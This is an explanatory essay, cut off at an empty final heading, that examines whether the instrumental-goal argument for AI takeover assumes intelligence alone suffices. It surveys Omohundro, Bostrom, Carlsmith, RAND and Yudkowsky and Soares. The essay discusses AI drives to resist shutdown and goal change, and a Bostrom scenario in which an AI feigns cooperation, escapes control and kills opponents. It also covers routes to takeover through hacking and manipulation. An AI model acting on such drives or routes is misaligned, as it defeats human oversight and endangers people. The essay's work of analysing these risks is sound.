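# Does the instrumental-goal argument for AI takeover assume that intelligence is enough?

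## What is the instrumental-goal argument, and what is the objection to it?

The instrumental-goal argument is one of the main reasons researchers give for thinking that advanced AI could take control of the world away from people. The argument is that an AI system with almost any aim would find power useful for reaching it, so the system would try to gain power, and would succeed if it were intelligent enough. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward the core idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave it the wording that later writers usually quote. A common objection is that intelligence is not enough, because a system would also need practical means of taking over, a place in the world from which to use them, and a disposition to try. Critics and defenders disagree about whether the argument overlooks these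 conditions or includes them implicitly.

### Goals, drives and convergence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. For almost everyone, filing a tax return is an instrumental goal. People file because failing to do so causes trouble that would interfere with what they care about, such as raising children or sailing. Bostrom uses this example to illustrate that people with very different final goals still share this instrumental one. Someone could therefore predict with fair confidence that a stranger would file a tax return without knowing anything about the stranger's ambitions.

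(With AI systems, "want" and "seek" are shorthand for the outcomes that a system's choices tend to favour. Nothing about feelings follows.)

Omohundro applied this kind of reasoning to machines. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. His running example is a seemingly harmless chess-playing robot. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later summarized each drive in one sentence about chess. A robot that is off plays no chess, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. If more resources make for better chess, it has a reason to get more resources. It also has reasons to resist any change of goal that would mean less chess, to copy itself, and to improve its own algorithms. Omohundro allows exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn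 itself off, but thinks they matter little for real systems.

The robot example rests on an argument from economics, which Omohundro (2009) illustrates in *AGI-08 Talk* with a traveller. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without becoming better off by their own standards, and other agents can exploit the weakness for profit. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such flaws. By the expected utility theorem, a result from microeconomics, an agent without these flaws behaves as if it had a utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical score. It chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average score, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. A chess robot built this way would evaluate being switched off in the same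 way, and shutdown would score very low.

Bostrom is less convinced by that step. He points out that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a cunning bookmaker loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs, and saves the effort of correcting them. He also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge that willpower sometimes resists. His own thesis, instrumental convergence, is about agents' reasons for acting. He calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values.

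Bostrom discusses five instrumental goals. The first is survival, because an agent whose goal lies partly in the future can usually do more for it by still being around. The second is keeping its present final goals, since an agent that loses a goal stops working for it. Bostrom thinks this may be more basic than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself need not care about any particular copy. The third is self-improvement, though an agent that can rely on good expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. The fourth is better technology, which turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.

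The last instrumental goal is acquiring resources, and even an agent with a modest final goal may pursue it. For example, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if acquiring more resources has no downside for it and no other action scores higher.

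This is alarming mainly because intelligence may not bring good goals with it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. A system could therefore be excellent at planning, and its only final goal could be to calculate the digits of pi.

### From "very intelligent" to "humanity loses control"

In popular writing the argument gets much shorter. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Couldn't we just turn AGI off*, needs only a few sentences: any highly competent agent with goals will want more power and resources and will want to stay switched on, and it might pursue this by copying itself or by lying. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a fuller version. It begins with the difficulty of stating exactly what people want from a machine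 (King Midas got precisely what he asked for). It also includes an intelligence explosion, in which a system improves its own intelligence, uses the gain to improve it further, and soon leaves humans far behind. Without the detail, the argument has four steps:

1. Developers build a very intelligent system whose final goal differs from what people really want.
2. Survival, resources and freedom from interference would help the system to reach that goal, and it is intelligent enough to work this out.
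3. It therefore seeks them, and it resists when people try to shut it down or correct it.
4. Because it is far more intelligent than the people opposing it, it prevails, and humanity loses control.

Step 4 is the first step that requires the system to succeed as well as try. The first three could all be true of a system whose operators notice what it is doing within the hour and shut it down.

Step 4 in the reconstruction by Swoboda and colleagues rests on a list of cognitive advantages: strategic planning, processing speed, memory, pattern recognition and persuasion. The argument is that a system with these could probably anticipate and counter human attempts to control it, so people would find it virtually impossible to regain control. Taken literally, this goes from intelligence to victory with very little in between. The premises don't mention factories, bank accounts, network connections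 or human accomplices. Perhaps the argument's defenders expect readers to fill these in, but someone who reads only the short version can fairly ask about them.

### The feasibility objection

The feasibility objection is that takeover or extinction requires capability, deployment and will, and does not follow from intelligence alone. These words are all used loosely in everyday speech, and much of the dispute comes from confusing one with another.

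Intelligence is the cognitive ability a system shows on tasks, including prediction, reasoning, planning and problem solving. Bostrom uses the word in nearly the same way, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Capability is the ability to bring about a given result in the world with the means available, which include intelligence but may also include money, machines and helpers. A brilliant engineer in a prison cell can no longer build a bridge, though she is as intelligent as she was before. Capability is also specific to the task, so a system may be very capable of writing software and unable to run a mine.

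Deployment means putting a system to use, with whatever tools, permissions and authority its operators give it. Access means what the system can actually reach and affect, with or without permission. The two usually roughly match. But if someone configures a network badly or the system finds a way around a restriction, it can have wide access even though it was given few permissions. The objection is strongest when access is narrow, which can't be determined from a list of permissions.

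Will is a system's disposition to choose a bid for power over its other options. A system can have it without being conscious or malicious, but finding power useful is not enough. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses himself as an example. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

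The same can be true of a machine. Suppose a bank puts an AI agent in charge of its payments, with authority to move any sum, and the agent is good enough to send a fortune to its own account without anybody noticing. It has the capability and the deployment, but if its goals rank keeping honest books above anything the money could buy, it lacks the will and leaves the money where it is. Making the agent more intelligent would improve its chances of getting away with the theft. Whether it would then prefer to steal depends on its goals, and by the orthogonality thesis those do not follow from its intelligence. The thesis therefore rules out assuming either that a brilliant system must be benevolent or that it must be a thief.

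A detailed version of the objection comes from Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes how he, an engineer and a mathematician tried to refute their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change, and asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. They concluded that it would have to do four things: form the objective of causing extinction; gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launch systems or chemical plants; persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing for long enough; and keep operating with no humans left to support it.

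In the vocabulary above, the objective is a matter of will and control of the physical systems is a matter of access, while persuasion, concealment and self-sufficiency are capabilities. The team concluded that the project would fail without all four requirements, but Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody could create an AI that meets them, perhaps without meaning to. The objection therefore identifies premises that the four-step argument leaves out. A defender may be able to supply them, but a high score on tests of reasoning is not enough to establish them.

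### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

How much a system would need depends on whether the outcome is takeover, disempowerment or extinction, and writers on both sides often conflate the three. Takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, with or without a deliberate takeover and with or without deaths. Extinction is the death of all humans.

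The four-step argument describes a takeover, which does not require that anyone die. A takeover does require everything on the objector's list: the will to attempt it, the access to start it, and enough capability to win against people who fight back. Bostrom later called a sufficient lead in capability a "decisive strategic advantage".

Humanity can lose control without any AI system trying to seize it. This would happen if governments and companies handed more and more decisions to AI systems until nobody could take them back. The systems' capability and deployment would be enough. An objector who shows that AI systems lack the will to seize power has therefore answered the argument for takeover, but has not ruled out this slower loss of control.

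Extinction is much harder to achieve, because people are numerous and live nearly everywhere. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the species. Firing all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely not cause extinction either. His team found two methods that might. One is a combination of pathogens, provided that the AI also reached the communities that would isolate themselves. The other is secretly manufacturing a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide. The RAND study did not count lesser catastrophes or social collapse, which is reasonable for a study of extinction but limits what can be concluded from it about takeover. An attack that left 800,000 scattered survivors would not count as extinction,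 but it could still leave AI systems in control of the planet.

The term "existential risk" makes it easier to confuse one outcome with another. Philosophers commonly use it for extinction, permanent collapse, or an inescapable dystopia, whereas Swoboda and colleagues propose to understand it primarily as extinction, since that is what the AI debate mostly discusses. Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad examines, avoids the problem by giving each stage its own premise, so a critic can accept one and reject the next. His premises include the claims that some AI systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, that this will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity, and that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

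Extinction could also follow takeover. In the LessWrong discussion under *Yes RAND AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the RAND study, one participant argues that the study misplaces the difficulty, because extinction is hard only for an AI that has not yet taken over. An AI in control of a population could set one part of it against another or have a few people build weapons on a pretext, and if its control were secure, it would be in no hurry. This is a strong objection to the RAND team's survivor counts, but it makes the risk of extinction depend entirely on takeover and the conditions for it. The AI would also still need a reason to kill people. Bostrom offers two in a footnote, that humans might be a threat to it and that they are certainly physical resources.

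## Do the argument's authors assume that intelligence is enough?

Bostrom does not assume that intelligence is enough, although some people who summarise him do. His instrumental convergence thesis is about what agents have reason to pursue, and it implies nothing about whether they succeed. In *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that made the argument famous, he concludes that an AI could take control of the world, and he spends two chapters on the extra premise this requires. One-paragraph summaries of the argument usually include the conclusion but omit that premise.

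### What follows from convergence alone

In the 2012 paper, Bostrom argues only that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons, which makes it easier to predict that it will pursue resources or try to survive. Recognising those reasons doesn't ensure that the agent will succeed. A geologist with no money can have excellent reasons to acquire a gold mine, and understand them perfectly, without ever getting one.

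Bostrom also qualifies the claim about pursuit. An agent that lacks the technology to acquire resources easily, or to turn raw matter into something useful, may often find that the effort isn't worthwhile. The same may hold for an agent whose competitors have similar powers, especially if it starts late and they have already taken the available resources. His most dramatic examples, such as self-copying probes that spread through the universe, concern a superintelligence with no significant rivals or opposition, which he calls a singleton. For a superintelligence that can't rule out powerful rivals, he says that strategic considerations complicate the analysis in ways nobody yet fully understands.

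The paper's warning about humanity is conditional too. An AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi would turn on people if it expected to get more digits by destroying them than by cooperating. Bostrom doesn't argue that this situation will arise. In his closing sentence he writes that future agents "might be able to leverage their superintelligence into extreme levels" of power, and he makes no stronger claim in the paper.

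### The premise about winning

*Superintelligence* goes further, because Bostrom combines convergence with orthogonality, which he also defends in chapter 7, and with the premise that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, the subject of chapter 5. A participant in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, gives Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

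Chapter 8 combines three claims: the first superintelligence may have the power to shape the future of life on Earth, its final goals could easily be nothing like human ones, and it would probably have instrumental reasons to acquire resources without limit. People are made of usable matter and need many of the same resources to stay alive. The superintelligence could therefore have both the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction. This conclusion depends on the decisive strategic advantage, because without it the system would have the reason but lack the power.

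Bostrom argues for the advantage in two stages. In Chapter 5, he argues that if a project reached superintelligence well before its competitors, it could use its lead to stop them catching up. In Chapter 6, he discusses how a system could use such a lead. He lists "cognitive superpowers", such as hacking and social manipulation, each of which would have to exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. He also describes a takeover scenario, which Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014) summarises. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, and it eventually becomes the main source of its own improvement. It then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and escapes from human control if it needs to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

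The scenario may be implausible, but Bostrom clearly noticed that a system must get from its developers' computers to a position of strength. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a formal reconstruction of the book, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2017) makes this step a separate premise, called "Superpower". According to this premise, an early superintelligence could take control of any resource on the planet, people included, because it would have both the mental and the physical means to do so. By including physical means, it covers much of what people who raise the feasibility objection say the argument leaves out.

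Members of Grace's reading group debated the premise directly. One participant quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The participant thought this bar was too high, because a project could instead overpower a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than the world economy grew. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest fraction of the world's output, and that after a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought that a firm that dominated the economy was more likely to lose its assets to force than to steal everyone else's. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive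 advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a jump.

They also disagreed about the closest historical parallel. One participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in the first year after it built atomic bombs. Another doubted this, since the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry. Grace added that even if the United States could have done it, any small group within the country would have found it hard. The physicists who invented the bomb did not command the air force, and an AI that designed a superweapon would have the same problem unless it also controlled the people or machines that could use the weapon.

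These are serious doubts about whether the premise is true. They are no evidence that Bostrom overlooked it.

### Six premises, and the ones that go missing

The philosophers Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, set out what they call the "Ur-argument", the common core of many arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence. It has six premises:

1. Intelligence: people can build AI systems that are smarter than humans and have goals.
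2. Capability: such systems will be extremely effective at pursuing their goals.
3. Power-seeking: natural pressures will push them to pursue power at humans' expense, unless people add specific safeguards or the systems' goals happen to fit human well-being.
4. Non-alignment: by default, the safeguards will be absent and the goals will not fit.
5. Incentive: people will want to build such systems despite the risks.
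6. Superiority: once the systems exist, people will find it extraordinarily difficult to stop them from gaining power and harming humanity.

The argument's conclusion is that humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe. Intelligence, Capability and Superiority are separate claims in the argument, and one can be true of a system when another is false. A system might plan the world's shipping far better than any human could. It would be smarter than people at this work and extremely effective at reaching its goal, so Capability would be true of it, but Superiority would be false because a port authority that disliked its plans could still disconnect it.

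The four-step version of the argument leaves out some of these claims. It includes Intelligence and Non-alignment in its first step and Power-seeking in the next two, but it doesn't state Capability as a separate claim. It includes Superiority only as a supposed consequence of being "far more intelligent" than the opposition, so nobody has to defend it separately. It also omits Incentive, because it starts after someone has built the system. In their own summary, Levinstein and Rushing instead list only Capability and Power-seeking as the argument's crucial premises. That choice makes sense because their paper is about those two, but a reader who saw only the summary would find nothing about whether people could fight back.

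Even the full list has no premise about access. The incentive premise covers people wanting to build the system, but not what they will connect it to. Levinstein and Rushing return to this later, when they discuss a system's "initial non-cognitive endowment". The system might have an internet connection but no body or money, which would affect which plans could work. It might want humans around to trade with, because some of its goals would require physical work. Its dependence on electricity could make a takeover much harder, and even if a takeover were feasible, the system might have simpler and more attractive options.

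Levinstein and Rushing also think the word "power" in the Power-seeking premise is ambiguous. Suppose two people are travelling to the airport by bus, and only one has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. That traveller has more power in one sense, because she can still carry out her plan if something goes wrong. Almost any planner with a distant goal has reason to want power of this kind. The kind that threatens humanity is control over resources that people need, and a robust plan may not require it. An AI that calculates pi needs computer chips, for example, but it might do better to help maintain an economy that keeps producing and improving chips than to seize the chip factories. Levinstein and Rushing conclude that people who don't know a system's goal and the best way to reach it should be agnostic about whether the system would seek power in a dangerous way. They personally put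 the probability at 25 percent.

So the short version leaves out a premise about success. It also overstates how strongly "power is useful" supports "the system will take power from us."

### How much rests on an easy takeover

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) reformulates what he calls the classic argument. He finds that argument in Bostrom's book and in much of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. The labels below are added for convenience.

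1. Planning agents: people will build AIs that make and carry out plans, know enough to consider taking over, and care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period for a takeover to be worthwhile.
2. Easy takeover: some of these AIs will be so powerful that taking over the world is very easy for them, almost certain to succeed, and possible by a great many methods.
3. Ambition: most AIs with such motives will see at least some extra value in having taken over, compared with the best benign alternative, meaning whatever they value most among the options that involve no takeover.
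4. Inhibitions: because there are so many easy routes, the AI will find one that does not require anything it is averse to doing.
5. Failure: because success is nearly certain, the AI's aversion to a failed attempt will make no difference.
6. Choice: the AI will therefore rationally choose takeover over the best benign alternative.

Carlsmith's main point is that the argument is "loading very heavily" on the claim that takeover is easy. This is clearest for the premise about failure. Suppose an AI's only goal is that at least one paperclip exists, and it is 99.9 percent sure that it has made one. If it took over the world, it could check until it was certain and make spares. But if an attempt has a 1 percent chance of ending with the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed, trying gives the AI at most a 99 percent chance of reaching its goal, so it does better not to try. Takeover is the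 better choice only if the chance of failure is below 0.1 percent. Bostrom's own paperclip example is similar, and Carlsmith replies that its silliness shows how little effort and risk Bostrom imagines takeover would involve.

The premise about inhibitions depends on how many routes to takeover the AI has. Suppose its developers have given it a strong aversion to lying. If it has a thousand routes, some may involve no lies, or only lies that its internal idea of "lying" doesn't cover. But if every route involves deceiving people or hacking into data centres, even a fairly rough aversion to both might block them all.

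Ambition also depends on easy takeover, though less obviously. Someone might gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but turn it down if they had to reduce it to a nuclear wasteland first. Whether an AI wants to take over likewise depends on the value of the takeover it could actually achieve. An AI may also care about several things at once. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to make one paperclip and spend the week with their family. Taking over the world would make the paperclip slightly more certain, but it would require a month away from home. A defender of the argument can answer that a sufficiently powerful AI could take the kingdom undamaged, or conquer the world without leaving the family. Each answer assumes that takeover is even easier, which makes the premise harder to believe.

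The claim about planning agents is the only one that doesn't depend on how easy takeover is, and Carlsmith finds a gap there too. People may well build AIs to make money over the next year, but those AIs won't necessarily care about the rest of history. He adds that the classic argument usually involves a single superintelligence and is much less informative about cases where several AIs would have to cooperate to win.

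In the comments, one reader objects to Carlsmith's remark that writers move quickly to the "assumption" that trying to take over is the rational strategy. The reader says that a claim someone has argued for is a conclusion, even if the argument is too weak to support it. The objection is fair here, because the instrumental-goal argument ends with that claim about strategy. The same distinction applies to the claim that takeover would be easy. Carlsmith grants elsewhere in the discussion that Bostrom and Yudkowsky do try to give reasons for expecting superintelligences to be capable of an easy takeover, which is why they emphasize decisive strategic advantages so much.

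Carlsmith makes another concession that helps the objector. He doesn't think there is a very clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking from AIs that could not take over so easily. Instead, he sees a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier. But if AIs could in fact take over easily, he considers the situation extremely scary, and he suspects that many sceptics would agree if they really imagined it.

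### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object instead that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Getting out of human control takes general intelligence, which is the kind humans have, but to a greater degree. Orthogonality holds for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

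Müller and Cannon then ask whether either meaning of intelligence could work for both premises. A purely instrumental system seems too narrow to be dangerous. Go programs already play far better than people, but they threaten nobody because they have no conception of anything beyond the board. To become a threat, a Go program would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. But a system that could think this broadly should also be able to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to suppose that its thinking would stop short of ethics.

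The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. All the reasoning in these stories, including the reasoning about banks and off switches, serves the system's goal. A superintelligence could think about ethics and ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. To answer, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its current goal.

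Häggström allows that a paperclip-maximising system might give up its goal for the sake of paperclips, for example if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the system changed its goal, and promised a huge number of paperclips if it did. He also admits that his reply fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who discovers them must act on them. He is sceptical that all three conditions hold but can't rule it out. He concedes that part of his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

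Häggström adequately answers the charge that the argument is invalid. Being able to reflect on a goal doesn't give a system a reason to abandon it, so a system could have broad enough intelligence to be dangerous and still keep its original goal. But this dispute is about which goals a superintelligence would pursue. Neither side questions whether it would be out of human control, which Müller and Cannon support by saying that "it is hard to control entities which are more intelligent than humans". Their reconstruction of the argument puts the arrival of superintelligence and humanity's defeat by it into a single premise. A critic who objects that the argument goes straight from intelligence to power could cite this premise as a good example, though it was written by two opponents of the argument.

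### Can a definition settle the question?

Häggström's paper seems to offer a quick justification for that premise. He writes that a high enough level of instrumental intelligence is just what a paperclip maximiser needs, because such intelligence is by definition good at achieving goals. He, Müller and Cannon all quote a well-known definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If the word means this, a superintelligence that tries to take over and fails can seem like a contradiction.

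The ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments doesn't guarantee success in every environment. A brilliant engineer would achieve her goals in most places, but she can't build a bridge from a prison cell. Similarly, a system could do superbly across thousands of environments and still fail in the one where its operators monitor it and control its electricity supply.

A defender could define a system as superintelligent only if it would win in the actual world with the means it actually has. A superintelligence would then win by definition. But this would make intelligence depend on circumstances, so the engineer would become less intelligent whenever a guard locked her door. The whole difficulty would also then be to show that somebody will build such a system. That claim would now cover money, machines and access as well as reasoning, so no score on a reasoning test could establish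 it.

Bostrom used "intelligence" in 2012 only for reasoning skills, and in 2014 he defined a superintelligence by its cognitive performance. Neither definition includes success, so he needs a separate premise about decisive strategic advantage.

### Which versions make the assumption

The convergence thesis by itself doesn't assume that intelligence is enough, because it isn't about whether an AI would succeed in achieving its goals. For the same reason, it can't support a prediction of takeover without further premises, and a writer who cites only the thesis for that prediction has left out most of the argument.

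Bostrom doesn't make the assumption in his full argument either. He may be wrong about how quickly one project could pull ahead, and his premises show more directly that the first superintelligence could be catastrophic than that it would be by default. Carlsmith's analysis also shows that Bostrom relies on the decisive strategic advantage twice, first to show that the system would succeed in taking over and then to show that it would try, since an AI facing real drawbacks and a real chance of failure might prefer to leave the world alone. If the premise about capability is weaker than Bostrom thinks, his case that the AI would try is weaker too.

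The popular four-step summary does assume that intelligence is enough. It replaces two chapters of Bostrom's book with the words "because it is far more intelligent". Its defenders can fix this by stating the missing premise, but they then have to explain how a system that starts as software, with only its ability to think, could come to overpower everyone else.

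## Could intelligence by itself bring power?

A system that starts as software has no money, allies or means of doing physical work. Defenders of the instrumental-goal argument answer that it could get all three by thinking, as long as it can exchange messages with the outside world. Clever people already make money using only a computer, and money can hire others to do physical work. If the defenders are right, nobody has to give the system access and resources, because these are the first things an intelligent system would acquire.

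### From one superpower to the rest

The most detailed account of how this might work is Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8* gives six of them, with the use that each would have for a system trying to take control of the world:

| Superpower | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising the system's own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
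| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

A system wouldn't need all six at the start. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* describes how it could use some of them to gain others. A system with a network connection that was outstanding only at hacking could steal a large sum of money. With that money and ordinary human persuasive ability, it could get AI researchers to improve it, and the improved version could then acquire the skills it still lacked. A system that was outstanding at technology research could raise the money by selling inventions, if it had a basic ability to operate in the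 economy. One that was outstanding at persuasion could convince the researchers to help without needing the money.

The exchanges look plausible partly because the first skill is a superpower, which has to exceed the combined abilities of everyone else. A system that could out-hack every security team and intelligence agency on Earth would have little trouble getting rich. But a system only somewhat better than the best human hacker would face banks that have experience with skilled thieves, and each exchange would involve people who might refuse or notice something wrong.

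This problem came up when the reading group discussed an AI that could only trade shares. One participant feared that it might gather trillions of dollars and give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Another thought the world would shut the stock markets, or make buyers turn up in person and sign on paper, rather than tolerate this. Shares are valuable only because courts, banks and registrars recognise who owns them, and these institutions could stop doing so. A sensible trading system would presumably buy what it needed long before it owned enough to alarm anyone, but somebody would still have to agree to sell. A third participant therefore worried more about an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate, because it would already know how to deal with the physical world.

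Bostrom also describes a seemingly low threshold for taking over much of the accessible universe. He thinks a patient, well-coordinated singleton could eventually do it with only human intelligence. A singleton by definition has no opponents, so this is of little help to a new AI on Earth, which would have them.

### Acting without hands

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues bluntly that an AI could take over while acting only through a computer. In one of the book's online answers, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they argue that being on a computer with an internet connection isn't much of a limitation. An AI could pay people to help, blackmail them, trick them, or simply ask. It could also do anything that a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer.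 They point out that crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. On this view, an intelligent agent that couldn't act physically could still get things built if it could reach people willing to do the work.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give examples of existing AI systems getting people to act. When OpenAI switched off its model GPT-4o, the number of users who demanded it back surprised researchers at the company, though all the model had done was habitually flatter them. Language models have planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. Another model unintentionally caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

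Yudkowsky and Soares think that robots' ability to do physical labour is limited today more by software than by hardware. A sufficiently intelligent AI could take control of robots by hacking or deception, or a company might put it in charge of a fleet. They consider it plausible that a superintelligence wouldn't need robots, only a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

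These examples are good evidence that software can reach people and get them to act, but weaker evidence that it can get them to do things they would object to. Hundreds of people turned up for the parade because going to a parade is harmless, and the users who wanted GPT-4o back were defending something they enjoyed. It would be easy to find people to carry out a takeover plan if every step looked like that. Some dangerous steps might, since a laboratory assistant doesn't need to know what an order is for, but the examples don't show how many. The crime bosses had money, lieutenants and a reputation for violence before they were arrested, yet they have rarely taken control of the state that imprisoned them.

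### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Sceptics usually ask how an AI would take over. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about how disaster might happen, but Astral Codex Ten's *Book review* notes that they present it as one example and say that nobody can know for sure. They don't think their case depends on it. Someone who plays chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can be confident of losing without knowing how. Anyone who could predict all of Stockfish's moves would be as good at chess as Stockfish. In the same way, they argue, people can know that a superintelligence would defeat them without knowing how. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they regard loss of control as the one easy prediction about superhuman AI.

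This answers the demand for an exact plan, since people can't be expected to predict in detail the actions of something that plans better than they do. But the prediction about chess is safe because Stockfish starts with the same pieces as its opponent and has a long record of winning. If it started with only a king, it could never win, however well it played, because a lone king can't deliver checkmate. Somewhere between a lone king and a full set of pieces, better play becomes enough to overcome the opponent's material advantage. A new AI would start with very little, facing people who control the data centres, the armies and the power stations. Unlike a lone king, it could acquire more, but the dispute is over how quickly it could do so. A review in Lawfare treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

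If a prediction of AI takeover doesn't include a plan, it depends on a general rule that the more intelligent side wins. The usual evidence for that rule is the history of the human species.

### Apes, elephants and cats

The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a description of Bostrom's book, makes the standard comparison between humans and other animals. Humans have cleverer brains, although other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Humanity's fate could come to depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. In an earlier essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) credits human brains with complex social organisation and the accumulation of technical, economic and scientific advances. He thinks brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops.

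In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) disputes the inference from more intelligence to more power. He accepts for the sake of argument that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity preceded humanity's spectacular gain in power. But in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, he points out that a much larger increase came earlier and had no such effect. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would stand to a human as a human does to a mouse. Davis replies that it might instead be like an elephant to a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule them.

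MIRI's reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, objects that Davis presents Bostrom as making stronger claims than he does, including that intelligence can produce omnipotence. It argues that human power is limited in important ways, yet intelligence and accumulated knowledge still give humans a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, and an AI would need only the same kind of advantage over people. The reply is right about omnipotence, but it doesn't explain why the gap between an AI and people would resemble the one between humans and chimpanzees rather than the one between elephants and mice.

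A participant in the reading group suggests an explanation that would fit Davis's history. Human intelligence may be only slightly above the level a species needs to accumulate knowledge across generations. Bigger brains would have brought little extra power until our ancestors reached that level, after which a small improvement eventually gave humans control of the planet. If so, Davis is wrong to treat the earlier brain growth as evidence against the ape comparison. But the comparison also becomes a poor guide to the future, because one past threshold doesn't show that there is another just above human intelligence.

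The web developer Maciej Cegłowski uses different animals in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words. He says Stephen Hawking couldn't have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he modelled its behaviour, because his disability would have kept him from picking it up. Cegłowski thinks the comparison is fair because an AI would begin without a body, on a server. Einstein, who was able-bodied, would have had to use brute force, and the cat might have resisted him quite well. Cegłowski's last example is the Australian army, which tried to massacre emus in the 1930s with machine guns mounted on trucks, but the emus scattered and the army failed.

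Hawking could have asked someone else to put the cat in the carrier. Yudkowsky and Soares propose the same route for an AI, and Cegłowski himself says that the AI would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. People are easier to recruit than cats because they understand offers and can be paid, though they are also better at working out that someone is using them. Cegłowski's emu example supports a narrower point than he intends. It suggests that a scattered population is hard to exterminate, which matters for extinction, but it is little evidence about who would be in charge, since the emus survived a campaign without gaining any control over Australia.

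### Clever individuals and clever societies

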